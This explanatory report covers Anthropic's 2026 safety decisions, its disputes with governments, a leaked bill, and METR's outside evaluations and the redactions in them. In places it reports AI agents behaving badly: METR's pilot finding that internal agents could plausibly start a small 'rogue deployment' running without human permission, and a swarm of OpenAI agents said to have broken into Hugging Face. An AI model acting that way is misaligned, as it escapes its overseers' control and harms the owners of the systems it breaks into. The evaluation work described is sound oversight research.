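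Software makers had repaired less than 1 percent of the flaws, so Anthropic could not describe most of them without helping criminals. To be able to prove later what it had found, it published digital fingerprints of some of its reports, as the researchers who studied the Volkswagen immobiliser had done with their paper.

Eleven partners got access first, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations that maintain important software could also use the model. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use.

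The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and largely confirmed that it was unusually capable. The model solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the institute could not say how Mythos would do against a well-protected company. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws that the model had found.

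A security company called AISLE questioned how special Mythos was. It gave small, cheap models the pieces of code containing some of the published flaws, and the models detected many of the flaws. However, AISLE had already done the hard work of choosing which code to examine. It also sells a competing service.

Critics offered three commercial explanations for the restricted release. One was marketing, which Sam Altman suggested with a remark about selling bomb shelters. The independent tests show that Anthropic had not invented the danger, but they don't rule out marketing, because a true warning can also advertise a product.

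Another explanation was that Anthropic lacked the computers to serve everyone. A draft announcement that leaked in March described the model as expensive to run, and Anthropic charged five times as much for it as for Opus 4.6. But the same draft warned about hacking. A shortage could explain why Anthropic limited the number of users, but not why it gave away so much usage or chose organisations that repair software.

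Critics also suspected Anthropic of favouring important customers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic and were among the first partners. But they also make much of the software and equipment that other people depend on, so a company that cared only about security would probably have chosen them too.

On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its paying customers, relying on safeguards and monitoring instead of limiting access to a short list of users. The AI Security Institute found it about as good at hacking as Mythos. Anthropic's restriction therefore gave software makers only a few weeks before a similar model became widely available.

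### Conflicts with the US government

Anthropic also lost business because it limited how its models could be used. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and in early 2026 declared the company a supply-chain risk, which kept military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

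Anthropic could have avoided most of this by giving in, so the dispute is good evidence that its leaders will make sacrifices for a principle. They also benefited, because the publicity made Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. But the dispute concerned what customers may do with a model, not whether a company should publish its research. Anthropic was also not refusing all military work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports from June that the company had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to help with offensive hacking.

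That month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns it did not define. Anthropic withdrew the models on 12 June and restored them on 1 July. The withdrawal presumably cost the company money, but because it was not voluntary, it is not evidence either way about Anthropic's sincerity. It helps explain why Anthropic later proposed rules that would make it difficult for officials to block a model.

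### Looser promises

In September 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to develop models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. The policy committed the company to pause training if its precautions fell behind its models' abilities.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with a weaker one. It promised to delay development if it was leading the race and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on risk. Kaplan told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its competitors kept going.

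Kaplan's argument is reasonable, since a dangerous model does the same harm whichever company builds it. But competitors were also racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, which earned it a reputation for caution. The company withdrew the promise once it had much more to lose by pausing. The new condition also leaves the decision to Anthropic's own leaders, who have to judge how far ahead they are and how dangerous their product is.

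In September 2026 Anthropic chose not to submit a model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing, which made it harder for outsiders to check the company's own assessment. The institute did test Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November. The September decision is in some tension with Amodei's proposal two months later that the law should require independent testing, though a company may reasonably want its competitors to accept the same delay.

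### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage, from November to January. Some headlines wrongly described this as a paused release. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to make its behaviour more reliable. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

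Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Outsiders will find it easier to check later whether those people returned to their old jobs than whether the company would have been ready to start training in November.

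Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that had examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

Anthropic had listed on the stock market on 19 November, after raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, though the cryptography rumours may have caused the rise. Still, a company worried about its share price would have had good reason to publicise the delay widely once it had decided on it.

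Many people who worry about AI were unimpressed. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

### The call to pace the frontier

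Anthropic had been warning about recursive self-improvement since June. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes the company's proposal that AI laboratories, including Anthropic, prepare for a coordinated slowdown. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of the signers presumably own shares whose value depends on rapid growth, so they could lose money if the government agreed.

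In September, Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

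He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as an employee. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

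Amodei had not supported a pause in 2023. He said that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Anthropic's market position had also changed. A pause in 2023 would have kept it behind OpenAI, but by late 2026 it was at or near the front.

Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the September call, according to Axios. Hassabis and Musk ran laboratories that were not clearly in the lead, so they had less to gain from a slowdown that preserved the companies' relative positions. But all the established companies might gain if it also kept new competitors out.

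David Sacks charged that Amodei wanted a cartel. Companies that slow down together keep their places and save money on training, much as members of a cartel save money by not competing. Amodei had given Sacks some support by writing that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". House Speaker Mike Johnson also thought that companies were responsible for making AI safe, and he opposed a moratorium, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*.

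A slowdown would differ from an ordinary cartel, which limits supply so that its members can charge more, because the companies would still compete to sell the models they already had. Chinese developers and anyone else outside the agreement could also catch up. Anthropic did part of what Sacks had asked for when it delayed its own training in November, but it still wanted rules for everyone.

### Whom the rules would burden

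Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation. He also supports three bills to tighten controls on exports of AI chips, according to Mowshowitz.

| Proposal | Who would bear the cost | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, including for models still inside a company | All frontier developers, but paperwork is a larger share of a small company's costs | Large companies that already write such reports |
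| Compulsory testing by the government or testers it licenses | All frontier developers, especially any that must wait for a tester | Customers, and companies with good results |
| Outside evaluators inside each company | Companies that do not already have them | Anthropic, which has begun working with them |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | The companies that use AI most in their own research, including Anthropic | Companies catching up |
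| No training or release beyond certain abilities without better safeguards | The leaders first, then open-weight developers, who cannot monitor use or recall a model | Companies that sell access to closed models |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Chinese developers and American chip makers | American AI companies |

The waiting period is the hardest to explain as an attack on weaker rivals, because it would slow the leading companies most. But Anthropic's own trial will be much less demanding, with a wait of only 14 days. Limits based on a model's abilities could harm companies such as Meta most, depending on which safeguards the law required. Export controls fit both Anthropic's interests and Amodei's stated fear that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first.

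Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable when their carelessness causes harm. Both policies would cost Anthropic money. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan met with a "chilly reception" outside the company.

### The leaked bill

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress was much friendlier to AI companies. Politico published it on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court.

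*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties had introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, a judge would have to weigh how blocking a model would harm its developer, but the draft did not mention the harm of failing to block it. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI. Hashim thought its provisions on security and automated AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

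Sacks objected for the opposite reason. The draft treated a model as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and he said this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and its final training run cost $5.6 million. At the same price per operation, training a model to the threshold would cost about $17 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

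Kaplan's December disclosures help explain why Anthropic might want a low threshold. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and that public estimates had usually been too high. California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, so a similar rule could miss some of the most capable models. But no fixed threshold will work for long. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations now could need fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. Cheaper chips will also let ordinary companies exceed the threshold with harmless models. Limits based on tested abilities would avoid both problems, though tests are harder to write into law.

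An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said that lawmakers had asked what Anthropic's published ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, according to his statement as reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino promised to rewrite the part about state laws. On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

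The draft is unusually useful evidence because Anthropic did not expect the public to see it. It supports the charge that the company's private lobbying was softer than its public warnings. It does not fit the charge that Anthropic wanted strict rules to crush competitors, since weak auditing and a high bar for blocking models would have helped every frontier developer. Hashim thought Anthropic was trying to protect itself from an unpredictable government, which is plausible so soon after the forced withdrawal in June. The November essay moved towards the critics' position by supporting licensed testers and more freedom for the states, but only after the leak had embarrassed the company.

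### How far the evidence supports Anthropic

Anthropic's case is strongest for Mythos Preview. The company restricted an ability that criminals wanted and let defenders use it, and a government institute and the makers of affected software confirmed its claims. Selling the model widely would probably have earned more in the short term, unless a shortage of computers would have prevented wide sales anyway. The evidence on hacking also gives Anthropic's general warning more support than OpenAI could offer for its warning about GPT-2.

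Anthropic's secrecy about its methods is much harder to judge. The company has given the same reason for it since 2023, before it had significant sales, but it could test that reason by publishing old methods once everyone else had found better ones. The limits on Claude Fable 5 that Andrew Ng criticised are the clearest evidence that safety is a cover for other motives, because Anthropic kept using its own models to develop new ones. Anthropic might answer that it takes more care than its customers would, but it initially hid the limits from them, which safety did not require.

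Informed people without a stake in Anthropic mostly object that its remedies don't go far enough. Yoshua Bengio, who had warned the Senate about AI in 2023, told researchers in October 2026 that anyone who puts safety first should leave the frontier companies. He would be unlikely to say that if he thought the danger was a sales pitch. His advice also suggests that a company can believe its own warnings and still do less than the danger requires because it wants to keep competing.

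## What outside evaluators may publish, 2026

Bengio advised researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, but someone still has to check what those companies build, and outside evaluators now do some of this work. They test a company's models, read its internal safety arguments, interview its staff and publish a judgement of the risk. People who distrust the company can rely on that judgement only if the company does not control what the evaluator writes.

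### Why evaluators depend on the companies

Anyone can test a model already on sale, but evaluators need the company's help to learn how its unreleased models behave, how closely it monitors them and how fast they are improving. Companies mostly grant this access voluntarily, so they can choose the evaluator, set the terms and end the arrangement.

METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026, tries to limit this dependence. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. Companies pay other evaluators. Anthropic, for example, pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although it has said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

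Evaluators also lack an agreed standard to check companies against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She therefore wants companies to publish their evidence, so that many people can debate what it means and work out standards. METR has denied being an auditor, explaining in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

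Even so, an evaluator can catch mistakes. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The evidence included a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR (2026) found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to support the conclusion, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests.

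### Public support for independence, private requests for control

In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which relied on two unnamed people who knew about the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals.

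One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Another would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time, which would reduce leaks but make it harder for a small group of specialists to cover several companies. After the story appeared, Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators and OpenAI defended removing confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

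The companies were not necessarily contradicting themselves, since a company can let an evaluator reach any conclusion and still remove trade secrets from the text. But, as a third person told Reuters, the information a company most wants to protect may also show how risky its models are.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it wrote that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It wanted evaluators to see such information privately and publish their conclusions.

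### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By then, METR had been studying Anthropic for two months. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, because models that help build better models could make progress too fast for anyone to control. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

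METR's team held about 15 interviews and studied test scores for unreleased models, training records, staff numbers and employees' use of AI. Radar Digital reported that they could not search Anthropic's systems freely and that the company turned down some of their data requests. But they got more access than they expected, Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. Progress on more open-ended work may have been slower or faster.

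METR's calculation started from an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's index rose before and after October 2025. The result depended heavily on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress, compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same analysis with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
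| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using unpublished evidence as well | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The 95 percent interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficult the tests are. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1 times the old rate, Anthropic would hardly have sped up, so someone with only the test scores could not be confident that progress had doubled.

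METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up simply by increasing its computing power faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's faster progress. Both could be right, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the result.

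### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether its findings depended much on the missing material. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but it wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

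METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of forecasts and of the company's bottlenecks. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

These gaps matter more because, as METR explained, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers lose little by trusting an honest evaluator to report a measurement with only one reasonable meaning, but here they also had to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that they had to do so more than was ideal.

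METR disclosed a good deal about its own weaknesses. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period or earlier and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also warned that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic and METR planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic thus withheld this information from METR as well as from the public. A rival could learn something from a detailed account of Anthropic's computing, but much less from a single percentage for safety, which would help outsiders judge whether the company's spending matched its warnings.

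### Public and private wording in August

In August 2026 Anthropic published another risk report and gave METR a fuller, private version, so METR could also compare the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated that message to investors.

The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", Brinsa reports. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

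The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false. But readers could not tell how close the estimate was to 2, or that the company thought it might already have passed that point. A competitor could not build a better model from knowing either fact, so neither commercial secrecy nor fear of speeding up other developers explains the difference in wording. Anthropic may have wanted a short summary, or one that sounded less alarming.

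METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Crossing it matters because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when it needs stronger precautions.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company had revealed a lot of new information it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He thought better of Anthropic for this, on the assumption that it was not leaving out the worst without saying so.

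### The exchange with the UK Parliament

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. He gave the company a week to hand over the complete report or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

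Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not supply the missing information. White said it was "highly commercially sensitive" and could "accelerate other AI developers". White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. White did not go through the redactions one by one.

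In a second letter the same day, Byrne (2026) wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but saw no reason why a committee could not read it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic does not appear to have answered publicly.

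The two reasons White gave are hard to separate, because anything that helps rivals catch up with Anthropic also speeds up AI development, which Amodei thinks is already too fast to be safe. A company that cared only about money and one that cared only about safety would both refuse to publish such information, so the refusal is almost no evidence of Anthropic's motives.

Anthropic was open about the commercial reason. In October it had described some of its information as commercially sensitive, and in December White put that reason first. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, also gave both reasons in a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press.

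Byrne's second request is a better test of sincerity, because rivals would learn nothing from a copy that stayed confidential. Sharing a trade secret in confidence doesn't necessarily end its legal protection. A company that sincerely wants governments to slow AI down has something to gain by agreeing, because lawmakers are more likely to act on evidence they have seen. A company mainly interested in profit would see little benefit, and might worry that the committee would find something embarrassing or a reason for stricter rules.

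If Anthropic agrees, that will be fairly good evidence that it is sincere, although a company might also agree to avoid a public quarrel. A refusal would be harder to interpret. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and members of Parliament would probably need technical advisers to understand the material. Anthropic might also hesitate to give one government's legislators what it had not given others. But it could meet most of these objections by letting a few people read the report in a secure room, or by briefing the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with the company, and having it advise the committee. If Anthropic also refused these options, the fear of helping competitors would no longer be a convincing explanation.

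### METR's pilot with four companies

Companies had removed much less from METR's work earlier in the year. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how it monitored them. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without any human's knowledge or permission.

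METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. This finding was uncomfortable for the companies, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

This openness has limits, which METR itself acknowledged. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, as long as it did so before approving the use of its private information. METR also mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant, so smaller details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

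METR said that it relies on good relations with the companies and that this had influenced its work. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly serious. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided drawing attention to differences between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions but thought future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

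The terms of METR's work with Anthropic varied during the year, and stronger rights for the company did not always lead to more redactions.

| Published in 2026 | Subject | What the company could do | What METR reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Internal agents at four companies | Remove its private information or leave silently | Little of importance removed |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Review and edit METR's summary | METR approved the final text |
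| 20 October | Dangerous behaviour by models in high-stakes settings | Veto the review or remove any part of it | Nothing removed, minor changes to wording and method |
| 5 November | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Remove any information not already public | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

The September terms come from METR (2026), and the October terms from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked the entire October review but removed nothing from it. Jurkovic and colleagues had based that review only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal than METR did in November, when it had seen much more.

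The subject of the evaluation also made a difference. METR needed to know how an agent behaved and who was watching it to judge whether it could escape control. But an evaluator judging how quickly a company is improving its models has to look at how the company trains them, which is what competitors would most like to know. Anthropic redacted the most where the evidence was closest to its methods, which fits its explanation and a purely commercial motive equally well.

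### Safety research that stays inside

Critics also claim that companies leave some of their own safety research unpublished, even when it would not help a rival. Part of the evidence comes from former employees. Nicholas Carlini wrote that he had to force his security papers through Google's approval process. Miles Brundage, who had helped write OpenAI's final report on GPT-2, left the company in October 2024 partly because its limits on publishing had become too strict for him, though he thought some limits were reasonable.

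METR's work provides more direct evidence. An Anthropic employee arranged for someone from METR to work inside the company and look for weaknesses in its defences against its own agents. METR drew on this exercise in its report on the four companies, noting that it was discussing some of the findings for the first time. The August risk report also contained a good deal that Anthropic already knew and outsiders did not.

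In both examples the information did come out, so they show delay more clearly than suppression. Outsiders can't tell how much remains unpublished, because they have no list of finished studies to compare with the published ones. Much of it may be unpublished for mundane reasons. Writing a paper can take months, and a researcher at a company racing its competitors may prefer to start the next experiment. Some safety research also describes attacks that nobody can yet stop, which can be a reason to withhold it.

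Whatever a company's reason for withholding research, doing so also harms people outside it. A university group may spend a year on a method that a company has already tried and abandoned. Tao complained that mathematicians now do the same with problems. A smaller AI company may release a model with a fault that a larger one has learned to prevent. A company worried about catastrophe should want its competitors to use its safety findings more than any of its other research. If a company withholds a safety finding that would neither help attackers nor improve rivals' capabilities, safety can't be the reason.

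### A disclosure ladder

Under a 2026 proposal for a "disclosure ladder", companies would share evidence about safety but not the methods that build capability. This would give them an option between publishing everything and publishing only a conclusion. METR's assessment of Anthropic can illustrate how such a ladder might work, with the least sensitive information at the top.

| Information | What it would tell people about safety | What a rival could do with it |
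|---|---|---|
| How fast the models are improving, and how uncertain the estimate is | Whether safeguards have time to keep up | Very little |
| How much of the increase comes from AI | Whether progress is likely to keep accelerating | Very little |
| How much better the algorithms have become | Whether the overall estimate is believable | Learn how much there is to gain from similar work |
| What is slowing the company down | What might cause a sudden jump | Choose where to spend its own money |
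| How the improved training methods work | Little that the measurements would not | Copy them |

In METR's case, the public got the first item and a rough guess at the second. Anthropic removed estimates and details that belong to the next two, which are the items in dispute. Publishing such numbers would let outsiders check METR's reasoning, but it could also do commercial harm. A company that learns a rival has tripled the efficiency of its training knows that a large improvement is possible and may look harder for it. Physicists faced a similar problem in 1940, when publishing a single measurement of graphite could have shown German scientists that a purer material was worth having.

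A company could reduce that risk by publishing a range instead of an exact figure, or by waiting until competitors had caught up. It could also show the exact figures to several evaluators who did not depend on it for money or future access, and let them publish their disagreements. The company would still decide which information was too sensitive, unless someone else could overrule it. Under its November terms, METR could tell readers that a redaction mattered, but could not ask anyone to reverse it.
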